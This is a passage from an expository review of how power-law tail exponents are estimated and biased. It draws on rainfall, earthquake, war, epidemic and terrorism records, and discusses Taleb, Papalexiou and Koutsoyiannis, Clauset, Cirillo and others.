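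*Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020) criticises the method because its transformation is one of infinitely many that make a power law respect a cap, and each produces different moments. The data cannot distinguish between them, because they differ only near the cap, where there are no observations. This is a fair objection to treating the shadow mean as an estimate of a real but unobserved quantity. But at an alpha of 0.5, the three methods above differ by a factor of two, which is about how much the truncated mean changes if the exponent is off by 0.1 in either direction. Above an alpha of about 1.2, the choice of method hardly matters.

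### Taleb's correction

Before working out the transformation, Taleb discussed capped power laws with Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician who made power laws well known in finance. They agreed that if the uncapped mean was infinite, the mean under a very large cap should lie at the cap. In *Smooth Transformation of Pseudo-Power Laws*, Taleb writes that they "were wrong, at least about the mean".

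For an alpha of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, he gives means of 15.91, 52.4, 169 and 537 for caps of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. His formula gives values about 5% higher, with the same pattern. Each tenfold increase in the cap roughly triples the mean, and with the largest cap the mean is about half a percent of the cap. Higher moments are pulled much closer to the cap, which makes the standard deviation unreliable.

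Taleb concludes that the mean stays several orders of magnitude below the cap even for the wildest power laws, but his figures show a gap of about two orders of magnitude at the largest cap and less than one at the smallest. The gap also narrows as alpha falls. For large caps, the mean is about Gamma(1 − alpha) × H^(1 − alpha), where Gamma is the gamma function and H is the cap, so with an alpha of 0.1 and a cap of 100,000 it is about a third of the cap. The correction therefore holds for an alpha around 0.5 but not for exponents close to zero, which an analyst who sets no floor on alpha has to consider.

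### Ten events with a cap and no floor

A cap makes the predictive mean finite without a floor, but after ten events the mean still depends heavily on the cap and the prior. Suppose the estimated exponent is 1.5 and any event that would exceed the cap is set equal to it. With a prior proportional to 1/alpha, the predictive mean is 5.2 with a cap of 1,000, 14 with a cap of 10^5 and 33 with a cap of 10^6. If the exponent were known to be 1.5, the mean would be about 3 in all three cases. With the cap of 10^6, exponents of 1 or less have 14% of the posterior weight but contribute about 29 of the 33.

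Changing the prior has a similar effect. With a cap of 10^6, a prior flat in alpha gives a mean of 14, and one flat in xi = 1/alpha gives 84. With 100 events and the same estimate, all three priors give means between 3.1 and 3.4.

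## Tests against long records of rain, rivers and earthquakes

The exact results on small-sample bias assume a perfect power law, which real data never quite follow. Researchers can check these results in fields with many long records, for example by cutting a hundred-year record into ten-year pieces and comparing fits to those pieces with fits to longer ones. Studies of daily rain have measured the bias and found that short records make the tail look too thin on average. Earthquake catalogues show the same tendency, along with other errors that can be much larger.

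### Daily rain at 15,137 stations

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis (2013), in *Battle of extreme value distributions*, studied the wettest day of each year at 15,137 stations worldwide, with records of 40 to 163 years. They fitted the generalised extreme value distribution, whose tail depends on the shape parameter xi. When xi is positive, it is the Fréchet law, which has a power-law tail. When xi is zero, it is the thin-tailed Gumbel law, which engineers had traditionally favoured.

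Many records had gaps, so a year's wettest day may be missing. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis discarded a year's maximum only if at least a third of the year was missing and the maximum ranked among the lowest 40% for that station. They tested this rule by deleting days from 1,003 nearly complete records. The rule preserved the statistics of the maxima better than keeping every year or keeping only complete years.

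Estimates of xi were positive at about 80% of the stations. They averaged 0.092 but ranged from −0.59 to 0.76. The average rose from 0.077 among stations with 40 to 50 years of data to 0.116 among those with more than 120 years, and the share of positive estimates rose from 72% to 91%.

Stations with short records may differ from stations with long ones in other ways, such as climate. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis therefore took the 5,049 records of at least 80 years and cut them into pieces of 10 to 115 years, which gave 49,270 ten-year pieces and 1,046 pieces of 115 years. For pieces of n years, the estimates closely followed

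average xi = 0.114 − 0.69 × n^(−0.98),

standard deviation = 0.045 + 1.27 × n^(−0.70).

The average estimate of xi is 0.042 for 10-year records, 0.099 for 50-year records and 0.106 for 100-year records. As records lengthen, the average approaches 0.114 and the standard deviation approaches 0.045. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis take these limits as the mean and standard deviation of the true xi across stations, which would put 99% of stations between 0 and 0.23. The average xi then corresponds to a tail exponent of about 9, and exponents below 4.3 are rare. These tails are far thinner than those of wars or earthquake losses.

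By these formulas, record length explains only about a quarter of the rise from 0.077 to 0.116 across the groups of stations. The rest presumably comes from differences between the stations themselves.

As a check, Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis simulated 15,137 records of the original lengths, drawing the true values of xi from the corrected distribution. The simulated estimates averaged 0.104, against 0.092 in the real data. They call this a minor deviation, but it is about half the size of the correction, which raised the average from 0.092 to 0.114, and with so many stations it is unlikely to be chance. The corrected average may therefore be slightly too high.

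They conclude that the Fréchet law should replace the Gumbel law, and that nobody should use a negative xi for daily rain even when the data suggest one. They add that none of the 16 records longer than 140 years gave a negative estimate. That is weak evidence, because 9% of estimates from records over 120 years were negative, and at that rate 16 records would include no negative estimates about 22% of the time.

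### What the correction changes

The table shows the daily rainfall that a station should exceed once in 100 years and once in 1,000 years for different values of xi. It uses the average location (55 mm) and scale (18.7 mm) from the study.

| Shape parameter (xi) | Where the value comes from | Tail exponent | 100-year rain | 1,000-year rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gumbel law | none | 141 mm | 184 mm |
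| 0.042 | average estimate from 10 years | 24 | 150 mm | 205 mm |
| 0.099 | average estimate from 50 years | 10 | 164 mm | 240 mm |
| 0.114 | corrected average | 8.8 | 168 mm | 252 mm |
| 0.23 | heavy end of the corrected range | 4.3 | 208 mm | 372 mm |
| 0.76 | highest single estimate | 1.3 | 842 mm | 4,720 mm |

Correcting for record length raises the estimated 1,000-year rainfall by 23% with 10 years of data and by 5% with 50. Assuming a Gumbel law is a bigger mistake than skipping the correction. The Gumbel estimate of the 1,000-year rainfall is 184 mm, which would be exceeded about once every 160 years under the corrected xi of 0.114.

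The lowest exponent in the range gives much worse forecasts. The low end of the corrected range overstates the 1,000-year rainfall at an average station by almost half. The lowest exponent from any single station, 1.3, implies 4.7 metres of rain in a day, more than twice the highest daily total ever measured. That estimate came from a record of 61 to 70 years and almost certainly reflects chance or a recording error. The rainfall data therefore support a modest correction that depends on the length of the record, and they count against the lowest-exponent rule.

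For a single station, scatter matters more than bias. Estimates from 50-year pieces have a standard deviation of 0.127, more than eight times the average bias. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis correct for both. They subtract the average estimate for that record length, shrink the remainder so that the corrected estimates have a standard deviation of 0.045, and add 0.114. For a 50-year record, an estimate of 0 becomes 0.08 and an estimate of 0.3 becomes 0.19. The correction lowers every estimate above about 0.12, which includes about 43% of those from 50-year records, so it makes the tail thinner at many stations.

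They call the corrected estimate "unbiased", which is true on average over all stations but not for each one. A station with a true xi of 0.2 would get a corrected estimate of about 0.14 on average. A forecaster can also use the other stations' estimates to form a prior. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) uses the corrected rainfall range to motivate a prior on xi for snow loads. Such a prior keeps a short record from producing an absurd exponent, and the forecaster can still average over the plausible ones.

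Estimates of alpha are near 2 for the river Whiteadder and about 9 for daily rain, so a flood forecaster would need a correction based on other rivers rather than on rainfall.

### Rain above a high threshold

Serinaldi and Kilsby (*Rainfall extremes*, 2014) used every daily total above a high threshold instead of the yearly maximum. They kept only stations with less than 5% of days missing, which gave 1,898 stations for 1970 to 2011 and 113 for 1900 to 2011. The threshold was the 98th percentile of all daily totals, including dry days, which left about two events per season per year. They fitted the generalized Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood, whereas Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis had used L-moments, a method based on weighted averages of the sorted data.

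They cut the longer records into pieces of 10 to 110 years and fitted the same type of curve to the estimates. The table shows the results of their formulas for samples of different sizes.

| Season | Average xi from 20 events | From 75 events | From 200 events | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Spring | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Summer | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
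| Autumn | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

With 20 events, the average estimate is negative in every season, which implies an upper limit on rainfall that the longer records do not support. This is the clearest sign in the rainfall data that short samples make tails look too thin. The bias shrinks quickly, to between 0.02 and 0.04 with 75 events.

Serinaldi and Kilsby checked whether a true average xi of zero could have produced these estimates. Simulations with that average gave estimates that were systematically too low, while those with the limits in the table matched the real estimates almost perfectly. Their correction still leaves many stations with a negative xi, particularly in northern Europe. But at most 16 of the 1,898 stations were significantly below zero in any season, fewer than the 47 or so expected by chance if every station's true xi were zero.

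They suggest that the heavy tail may come from slow changes in climate. If the parameters of the rainfall distribution drift over decades, a long record mixes several distributions, as it does when the exponent changes between events. A short record may cover only part of that variation.

Estimates for other hazards do not necessarily have the same bias. *Reliability of Extreme Wind Speeds Predicted by Extreme-Value Analysis* (2023) drew samples from known distributions and compared three ways of predicting rare wind speeds. The average bias was minimal for all three.

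### A heavy tail that may not be a power law

A positive xi does not prove that rain follows a power law. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis showed this with a generalised gamma distribution, which matches typical daily rainfall but has a thinner tail than any power law. In theory, the maxima from such a distribution approach the Gumbel law, with a xi of 0, as the number of rainy days grows. But for the wettest of 87 rainy days, a typical number per year, the best fit had a xi of 0.10, close to their worldwide average of 0.114. The Gumbel law still fitted poorly even for the wettest of ten million days.

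Comparisons of whole tails have favoured heavy ones. *How extreme is extreme?* (Papalexiou, Koutsoyiannis and Makropoulos, 2013) compared four types of tail on 15,029 daily rainfall records and found that the heavier ones agreed better with the extremes. According to Serinaldi and Kilsby, the Pareto tail did best.

Ten years later Papalexiou was one of three researchers who argued for a different explanation. Marra, Amponsah and Papalexiou (2023), in *Non-asymptotic Weibull tails explain the statistics of extreme daily precipitation*, proposed a Weibull tail,

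P(X > x) = e^(−(x/lambda)^kappa),

where lambda sets the scale. If kappa is below 1, this falls more slowly than an exponential but eventually faster than any power law. Its local exponent is kappa × (x/lambda)^kappa, which keeps rising with size. With a kappa of 0.5, it doubles whenever the size quadruples. An exponent estimated from moderate storms would then be too low for the largest ones.

One study tested whether daily rainfall has a Weibull tail at 8,254 stations with at least 50 complete years of data. It fitted the tail at each station to ordinary rainy days, leaving out the size of every yearly maximum, and simulated 500 records from the fit. It rejected the Weibull tail if more than a tenth of the real maxima fell outside the range that held 90% of the simulated ones. The Weibull tail passed at 89% of stations. The test wrongly rejects a true Weibull tail 5% to 10% of the time,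 so the 11% rejection rate is only slightly higher than expected if every station had a Weibull tail.

The Weibull tail also reproduced the earlier evidence for a power law. Yearly maxima from the fitted Weibull tails appeared to follow the Fréchet law at about 98% of stations. When Marra and colleagues fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to rain simulated with Weibull tails, the fit was almost identical to the one for real rain.

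However, the study reports that its test often fails to reject the Weibull tail when the data really come from a generalized Pareto distribution. It shows that rainfall records do not require a power law, but it doesn't rule one out. The choice between the two tails hardly affects estimates for storms within the range of the data, but it matters for a dam that has to survive a storm far larger than any on record.

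The type of tail also depends on the period over which rain is totalled. *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (2026) analyses the wettest month of each year in England and Wales from 1950 to 2025. The estimated xi is −0.31, with a 95% interval of −0.52 to −0.09, which implies a fixed upper limit on monthly rainfall. A bias of the size found for daily rain would be far too small to explain this result. The paper attributes it to combining daily totals into monthly ones, which shortens the tail.

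### Pooling stations that are not alike

Short records are so noisy that engineers often merge data from several neighbouring stations into one "superstation". Wang points out in *On reducing bias at high return levels for extreme value analysis* that wind records often span only a few decades. Merging ten stations with 20 years each provides 200 station-years.

Pooling stations can make the estimated tail too heavy. El Rafei, Sherwood and colleagues (*Biases in estimating long-term recurrence intervals of extreme events*, 2023) used wind and rainfall extremes to show that even small differences between stations can pull the pooled fit towards the highest levels estimated for any one station. This bias can be larger or smaller than the sampling error, depending on the quantity. They conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated the risk.

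The reason is the same as for a mixture of exponents. Suppose that two stations have exponential tails, one with a mean excess of 1 above the threshold and the other with a mean excess of 1.5. The level that one event in a thousand exceeds is 6.9 at the calmer station, 10.4 at the stormier one and 9.4 in the pooled data. For one event in a million, the levels are 13.8, 20.7 and 19.7. As events become rarer, the pooled forecast increasingly resembles a forecast for the stormier station alone, and an engineer who used it at the calmer station would build far too high.

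Wang and Holmes (2023) replied in *Comment on “Biases in Estimating Long-Term Recurrence Intervals of Extreme Events”* with simulations in which pooling produced no bias and reduced the uncertainty, but they drew all their stations' data from the same distribution. The two results are compatible, because pooling works when the stations are alike and overstates the risk at most of them when they are not. In practice, an analyst must judge from short records whether the stations are alike, and small differences are hard to detect.

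The rainfall studies avoid this problem by fitting each station separately and then averaging the estimates of xi, which reduces the noise without letting the heaviest tail dominate.

### Earthquake magnitudes and the tail exponent

For earthquakes, the usual measure of the tail is the b-value of the Gutenberg–Richter law,

number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more = 10^(a − b × m),

where a depends on how active the region is. The b-value is usually close to 1, so each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale. The physical size of an earthquake is its seismic moment, the ruptured area multiplied by the average slip and the stiffness of the rock, and this grows by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, per unit of magnitude. The chance of exceeding a given moment therefore follows a power law with

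tail exponent = b/1.5 = 2b/3.

A higher b-value means a thinner tail. A b-value of 1 corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.67, so the mean moment would be infinite if there were no upper limit on moment. Without that limit, the mean would be finite only if b were above 1.5.

Because magnitudes are already logarithms, the standard estimate of b is 0.434 divided by the average amount by which magnitudes exceed the threshold. This is the n/S formula in different units, so it has the same small-sample bias. *Evaluating the incompleteness magnitude using an unbiased estimate of the b value* (Godano, Petrillo and Lippiello, 2023) shows that this bias is proportional to the square of the ratio of the standard deviation of these excesses to their mean. The ratio equals 1 when the Gutenberg–Richter law holds, so the paper uses departures from 1 to find the magnitude below which a catalogue is incomplete.

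Researchers often report b-values well above 1 for volcanoes and for earthquakes caused by injecting fluid underground. *Biases in estimating b-values from small earthquake catalogues* (Geffers, Main and Naylor, 2022) lists examples, including 1.5 from sets of 50 earthquakes at Etna and 1.7 from sets of 20 at Popocatépetl in Mexico. Small-sample bias is too small to explain these values. If the true b-value were 1, the average estimate would be 1.02 from 50 earthquakes and 1.05 from 20, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.25.

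Geffers and colleagues examined a different cause: the power law must break down at some size, because the Earth's crust cannot release unlimited energy. A common model multiplies the power law by e^(−x/corner), where x is the moment and the corner is the size around which the curve starts to fall away. They simulated catalogues of 10,000 earthquakes with a b-value of 1, some from a pure power law and some with a corner at magnitude 3.5. They then raised the threshold from magnitude 1 in steps of 0.1 and fitted both models to the earthquakes that remained at each step.

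When the corner was present but the catalogue covered only a narrow range of magnitudes, a standard criterion often selected the pure power law, and the estimated b-values were mostly between 2 and 3.5. The corner could be identified only when the largest earthquake was at least one magnitude unit above the threshold. Even with 1,000 earthquakes, the pure power law overestimated the b-value on average at every threshold.

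A b-value of 2.5 is badly wrong for the small earthquakes in such a catalogue, but it describes the tail near the corner fairly well. The tapered curve has a local exponent of 2b/3 + x/corner. With a b-value of 1, this exponent is 1.67 at the corner, which is equivalent to a b-value of 2.5, and it keeps rising beyond the corner. An analyst who replaced the estimate of 2.5 with 1 and extended the power law upwards would overestimate the chance of larger earthquakes.

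The simulations that have no corner directly test the lowest-exponent rule. In catalogues with a narrow range of magnitudes, the estimates ran from about 0.5 to 1.8, although the true value was 1. Using 0.5 would overestimate the frequency of earthquakes two magnitude units above the threshold by a factor of 10, and using 1.8 would underestimate it by a factor of 40.

Catalogues also miss many small earthquakes, which makes the estimated b-value too low, just as missing small events lowers the estimated exponent in any record. *Is Earthquake Replenishment Sufficient for Unbiased b-Value Estimation?* (2026) describes this as a principal source of bias. Instead of raising the magnitude threshold, researchers can use only pairs of earthquakes in which the later one is larger, because a network that has detected one earthquake will usually detect a larger one if it follows soon after. Whether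 a small catalogue makes the tail look too thin therefore depends on which of these errors is largest.

### The largest possible earthquake

A short record gives even less information about where the power law ends. Geffers and colleagues describe an analysis of the global catalogue in which the model with a corner fitted much better than the pure power law until 2004. The Sumatra earthquake of that year was so large that the pure power law became the better choice. They also cite an argument that settling the question would take at least 200 years of consistent global records.

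In March 2011 an earthquake of about magnitude 9 struck off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan. Official forecasts for that coast had allowed for little more than magnitude 8. The earthquake had about 30 times the seismic moment of a magnitude 8.

Suppose earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more strike a stretch of coast once a century on average, and the b-value is 1. Earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more then strike once in 1,000 years on average, so a 100-year record has a 90% chance of containing none. The largest earthquake on record is a poor guide to the largest possible one, because with a b-value of 1 the recorded maximum tends to rise by one unit of magnitude each time the record becomes ten times as long, until it nears the true limit.

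Error in the b-value matters much less here than the assumed maximum magnitude. If the estimate were 1.1 instead of 1, the forecast interval between magnitude 9 earthquakes would be about 1,260 years instead of 1,000. A forecast with a maximum just above magnitude 8 rules out magnitude 9 earthquakes, whatever its b-value.

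## Wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks: few events and poor records

Death tolls from wars and epidemics come from chronicles, tax rolls and guesswork, unlike rainfall and earthquake data, which instruments record on a consistent scale. The records also contain too few large events to split into subsamples and compare. Most of the estimated exponents are below 1, where the mean depends on the cap placed on event size. The table gives the main estimates, all converted to the tail exponent.

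| Record | Events above the threshold | Threshold | Estimated alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflicts, AD 1–2015 | 331 | 25,000 deaths | 0.67 | 0.57–0.80 |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | 51 | 7,061 battle deaths | 0.53 | 0.39–0.67 |
| Epidemics by total deaths, 429 BC–2020 | 25 | 200,000 deaths | 0.62 | 0.38–1.66 |
| Epidemics by intensity, 1600–1945 | 151 | 0.001 deaths a year per 1,000 people | 0.71 | 0.56–0.98 |
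| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | 994 | 10 deaths | 1.4 | 1.2–1.6 |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors, except the one for epidemic intensity, which uses the large-sample formula for the standard error of xi, (1 + xi)/√n.

### Two thousand years of armed conflict

Cirillo and Taleb, in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, counting both soldiers and civilians. They also included mass killings under Stalin and Mao. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 conflicts above 25,000 deaths and got a xi of 1.50 (standard error 0.12), which corresponds to an alpha of 0.67. Using only conflicts since 1500 raises alpha to 0.71. The fit implies about three wars as deadly as the Second World War, which killed 73 million people in their data, but the record has only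 one. That gap could easily be due to chance.

Death tolls for individual wars are unreliable. The toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is usually given as 13 million, with published estimates from 8 to 36 million, and Cirillo and Taleb think the true figure could be ten times smaller. Historians long inferred the toll from a fall in the tax census, but the census may have fallen partly because the rebellion left fewer tax collectors. Historians also group separate wars under one name, such as the Mongol invasions or the Hundred Years' War, which creates very large events that may not have been single events. Splitting them into 25-year pieces would be just as arbitrary. Wars in the Americas before European contact are missing altogether.

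Cirillo and Taleb used resampling to test how much this matters. Drawing death tolls at random from their published ranges barely changed the estimated alpha, as in Taleb's slides. They then randomly deleted up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, repeating this 100,000 times, and alpha stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the samples. It rose above 1 only when the deleted conflicts were mostly the largest wars. When they resampled the conflicts with replacement, alpha was 1 or more in fewer than 0.5% of samples.

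This is good evidence that random errors and omissions do not explain the low exponent. Errors that grow with size would still go undetected, for example if chroniclers exaggerated the largest ancient wars most or if bundling mostly created giant events.

Cirillo and Taleb estimated the mean from death tolls rescaled to the world population of 2015. For conflicts with more than 145,000 rescaled deaths, the sample mean is 17.7 million. The shadow mean, calculated from the fitted tail with the world's population as the cap, is 36.9 million, or 2.1 times as large. The ratio is 2.9 with a threshold of 50,000 and 1.85 with a threshold of a million. Putting the published parameters for the 145,000 threshold into their formula gives a shadow mean of about 30 million, which lowers the ratio to 1.7. This still supports their conclusion that the sample mean is too low, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

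### Rescaling deaths by population

Rescaling multiplies each death toll by the factor by which world population has grown since the event. The 13 million deaths of the An Lushan rebellion become 389 million, and the 73 million of the Second World War become 228 million, which reverses their order. The estimated 38 million deaths in the wars of the Three Kingdoms in third-century China become 1.35 billion. An uncertain estimate from a distant century can therefore exceed the toll of any well-documented modern war.

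In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Aaron Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population. Doing so assumes that every person adds equally and independently to the violence, so that doubling Canada's population would increase the violence of a war in Yemen. There is little evidence that war deaths grow in proportion to population. And because world population has grown so fast, dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to decline, even if wars have not changed. He accepts that population plays some role, but says a realistic correction would also have to include alliances, geography and trade.

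Cirillo and Taleb agree that rescaling inflates the death tolls of past conflicts, and say they used it to make their results comparable with earlier work. Rescaling hardly changes the exponent, which is 0.67 for the raw data and 0.63 for the rescaled data, but it changes the mean much more. For raw death tolls, they report a shadow mean between 1.6 and 7.5 times the sample mean, depending on the threshold.

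### Wars between states since 1823

Clauset avoids the worst records by using fewer wars. His data are the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 with at least 1,000 battle deaths, as listed by the Correlates of War project. The power law with a tail exponent of 0.53 passes a goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.78), but a test on 51 events rarely rejects anything.

To allow for uncertainty, he fitted a power law to many bootstrapped copies of the data and averaged the forecasts. This gave a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, and an average of one such war every 161 years. A plug-in calculation with an alpha of 0.53 and the same rate of new wars, one every 1.91 years, gives a 37% chance and an average of one such war every 218 years. Averaging the forecasts therefore raises the expected number of such wars by about a third, as the convexity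 of the exceedance probability would suggest.

These forecasts assume that the risk of war has stayed constant. From 1940 to 2003 there were only five wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years before that. Many scholars take this "long peace" as evidence that the world has changed. Clauset kept the dates of the 95 wars and drew their sizes at random from the observed sizes. Of the simulated histories, 62% contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. He estimates that the present pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

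Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar view from their longer record. Conflicts with at least five million deaths were 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied by more than that, so several decades without one are little evidence that the risk has fallen. But a test that needs another century to detect a real decline gives only weak support for a constant risk. Clauset says that his results rule out a dramatic change but not a modest one.

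### What 72 epidemics can show

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb applied the same method to a smaller record of 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens to COVID-19. Only 25 exceed the threshold of 200,000 deaths. The estimated xi is 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so the interval for alpha runs from 0.38 to 1.66 and includes values above 1, for which the mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge this, but prefer to treat the uncapped mean as infinite because other plots of the data also suggest that it is.

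They repeated two of their robustness tests. In the first, they changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, 10,000 times over, and xi was always above 1, with a standard deviation of 0.10. In the second, they deleted one to seven epidemics at random, and xi again stayed above 1. Neither test measures the main uncertainty, which comes from having only 25 events. The standard error of xi is five times the standard deviation from the first test. The 20% range is also far narrower than the ranges in their table, which gives 75 to 200 million deaths for the Black Death and 17 to 100 million for the Spanish flu of 1918–1920.

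For epidemics above the threshold, the paper compares a shadow mean of 20.1 million with a sample mean of 13.9 million, a ratio of about 1.5. But these means describe different groups. The formula reproduces 20.1 million only with the scale parameter for all 72 epidemics, whose sample mean is 4.9 million. With the scale for epidemics above the threshold, it gives about 57 million. When both means describe the same group, the shadow mean is about four times the sample mean for either group, so the paper understates the ratio.

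### Corral's alternative

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a lognormal distribution to the same 72 epidemics. All moments of a lognormal, including the mean, are finite even without a cap. The lognormal fitted the whole data set well, with a p-value of 0.95. He then simulated 72 epidemics from it, and they looked the same as the real ones in the plots that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of an infinite mean. One of those plots shows the largest event as a share of the total, which should shrink towards zero if the mean is finite. For this lognormal, the share shrinks far too slowly for the decline to be visible in 72 events.

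A test rejected the power law in favour of the lognormal unless the sample was limited to the 21 largest epidemics, those above about 350,000 deaths. The fitted exponent also rose with the threshold, as it would if the data were lognormal. A pure power law gave an alpha of 0.34 with a threshold of 33,000 deaths, while applying the n/S formula to the published table above 350,000 gives about 0.44. The generalized Pareto distribution gives a higher exponent, 0.62, from the same data because it allows for some steepening just above the threshold.

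The table shows how often an epidemic with more than 1,000 deaths would reach a given size under each of the three fits.

| Deaths | Lognormal | Generalized Pareto (alpha 0.62) | Pure power law (alpha 0.34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55 million | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 100 million | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.25% | 0.40% | 1.7% |

The smallest size in the table is the COVID-19 death toll after its first 72 weeks. The three fits agree there because eight of the 72 epidemics were at least that large, which is enough data to constrain them. At a billion deaths, the lognormal and generalized Pareto estimates still differ by less than a factor of two, although the generalized Pareto has an infinite mean unless it is capped and the lognormal has a finite one. The pure power law is the outlier, since it implies that one of the 72 epidemics should have killed a billion people, more than were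 alive during most of the period covered.

Corral shows that the data do not establish a power law, but he doesn't show that the risk of extreme epidemics is low. His lognormal has such a wide spread that its forecasts for the next few epidemics are almost as alarming as those of the model he criticises. The disagreement matters mostly for the mean, which depends mainly on the far tail and the cap.

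### Epidemics by intensity, and the next COVID-19

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled a record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, but it gives the number of deaths for only 182 of them. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and treatments ended many later epidemics, and they merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease. They measured epidemics by intensity, which is deaths per year divided by the world's population, rather than by total deaths. This changes which events count as extreme. HIV/AIDS has killed far more people than COVID-19 had after 72 weeks, but its intensity is much lower because the deaths were spread over decades.

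They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 151 epidemics above a low threshold, equivalent to about 8,000 deaths a year today, and estimated a xi of 1.40. This estimate changed little when they used thresholds up to 20 times as high, whereas the exponent in Corral's analysis did change with the threshold. They held the distribution fixed over time but let the number of epidemics per year vary, using counts from successive 20-year periods.

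Based on the counts for 2000 to 2019, an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once in 59 years, and one as intense as the Spanish flu about once in 400 years. Without lockdowns and other measures, COVID-19 might have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. An epidemic of that higher intensity should occur about once in 209 years, which gives a 38% chance of one in a 100-year lifetime. Marani and colleagues describe this 38% as the chance of a pandemic similar to COVID-19, but it applies to COVID-19 without those measures. For the intensity that COVID-19 actually reached, their figures imply a chance of about 82%.

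The record of total deaths leads to a similar conclusion for ordinary planning. Cirillo and Taleb entered COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, its toll in April 2020, which put it below their threshold. Five other epidemics since 1500 each killed at least 3.55 million people. Adding COVID-19 makes six in 520 years, or an average of one every 87 years.

Marani and colleagues report narrow intervals, such as 332 to 489 years for another Spanish flu. These come from changing each historical observation at random by up to 50%, so they leave out the sampling error from having 151 events. Moving xi to either end of its 95% interval, with the scale fixed, changes the 400 years to roughly 170 or 1,700. For COVID-19 the 59 years becomes about 38 or 118. (Estimates of the scale and of xi tend to offset each other, so the true ranges are somewhat narrower.)

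The uncertainty is much larger for more extreme events. In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimate that the average interval between pandemics that kill most of humanity is less than 12,000 years. The most intense epidemic in the record, the Spanish flu, killed 5.7 people in every 1,000 per year, so the forecast extends the fitted curve to nearly 100 times the highest intensity observed. With an alpha of 0.98 instead of 0.71, the interval would be about 14 times as long, and with 0.56 it would be about a fifth as long.

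### An attack as deadly as 11 September 2001

Terrorist attacks are better recorded than wars and epidemics, and there are many more of them. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 to estimate the probability that at least one would kill 2,749 or more people, the toll in New York on 11 September 2001. The next largest attack killed about 500.

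They first removed the 11 September attack so that it could not influence its own probability, then bootstrapped the remaining attacks 10,000 times. For each sample, they chose a threshold, fitted a tail above it and calculated the chance of at least one attack of the target size. They then averaged these probabilities.

| Tail | Chance of such an attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
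| Power law, threshold chosen afresh each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential, threshold 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal, threshold 10 | 11% | 6–17% |

Averaging over alpha alone makes almost no difference. A plug-in calculation with an alpha of 1.4 and the 994 attacks above the threshold gives 32%. With so many events, the error in alpha is small, and convexity should raise the expected number of such attacks by only about 3%. Re-estimating the threshold for each resampled data set adds more uncertainty. In about 15% of them the estimated threshold was 4 or 5 deaths and alpha averaged 1.21, and these heavier tails raised the average probability and widened the interval.

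The choice of threshold also matters. An earlier report for the US Department of Defense fitted a single power law to all deadly attacks and got an estimate of 23%, which fell to 18% when Clauset and Woodard corrected its inputs. The corrected model predicts that 4% of deadly attacks kill at least ten people, but the actual share is 7.5%, so its threshold is too low.

They did not average across the three types of tail, which are statistically indistinguishable on these data, because they thought a single figure would hide how little is known about the tail's shape. Equal weights, with the threshold at 10, would give a probability of about 20%. They conclude that, whatever the weights, an attack of this size was not exceptionally unlikely given the historical record.

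Other parts of their analysis suggest that even 35% may be too low. International attacks, in which the attacker and target come from different countries, make up 12% of the database. Their tail exponent is only 0.93, and on their own they give a 47% chance. An international attack can't be more likely than an attack of any kind, so at least one of these estimates is wrong. Pooling the data probably hides the heavier tail of the international attacks among the many domestic ones. When they fitted each weapon type separately and combined the results, the chance rose to 56%.

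A second database, with 38,255 deadly attacks, gave an estimated risk of 53%, with an interval of 12% to 85%. It uses a broader definition of terrorism that includes some massacres in the Rwandan genocide. The best-fitting threshold was 39 deaths and the tail exponent was 1.91. That is a thinner tail than in the first database, yet the estimated risk was higher. About as many resampled data sets, or more, gave an exponent near 1.4 as near 1.91, and those with the lower exponent account for much of the average.

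### The discussants' objections

The journal published several replies to the paper, and Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) lists the disputed assumptions, including that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars and terrorist campaigns*, later found similar regularities in the attacks of individual terrorist organisations. This makes the general shape of the distribution more credible but doesn't show that the pattern extends to the largest attacks.

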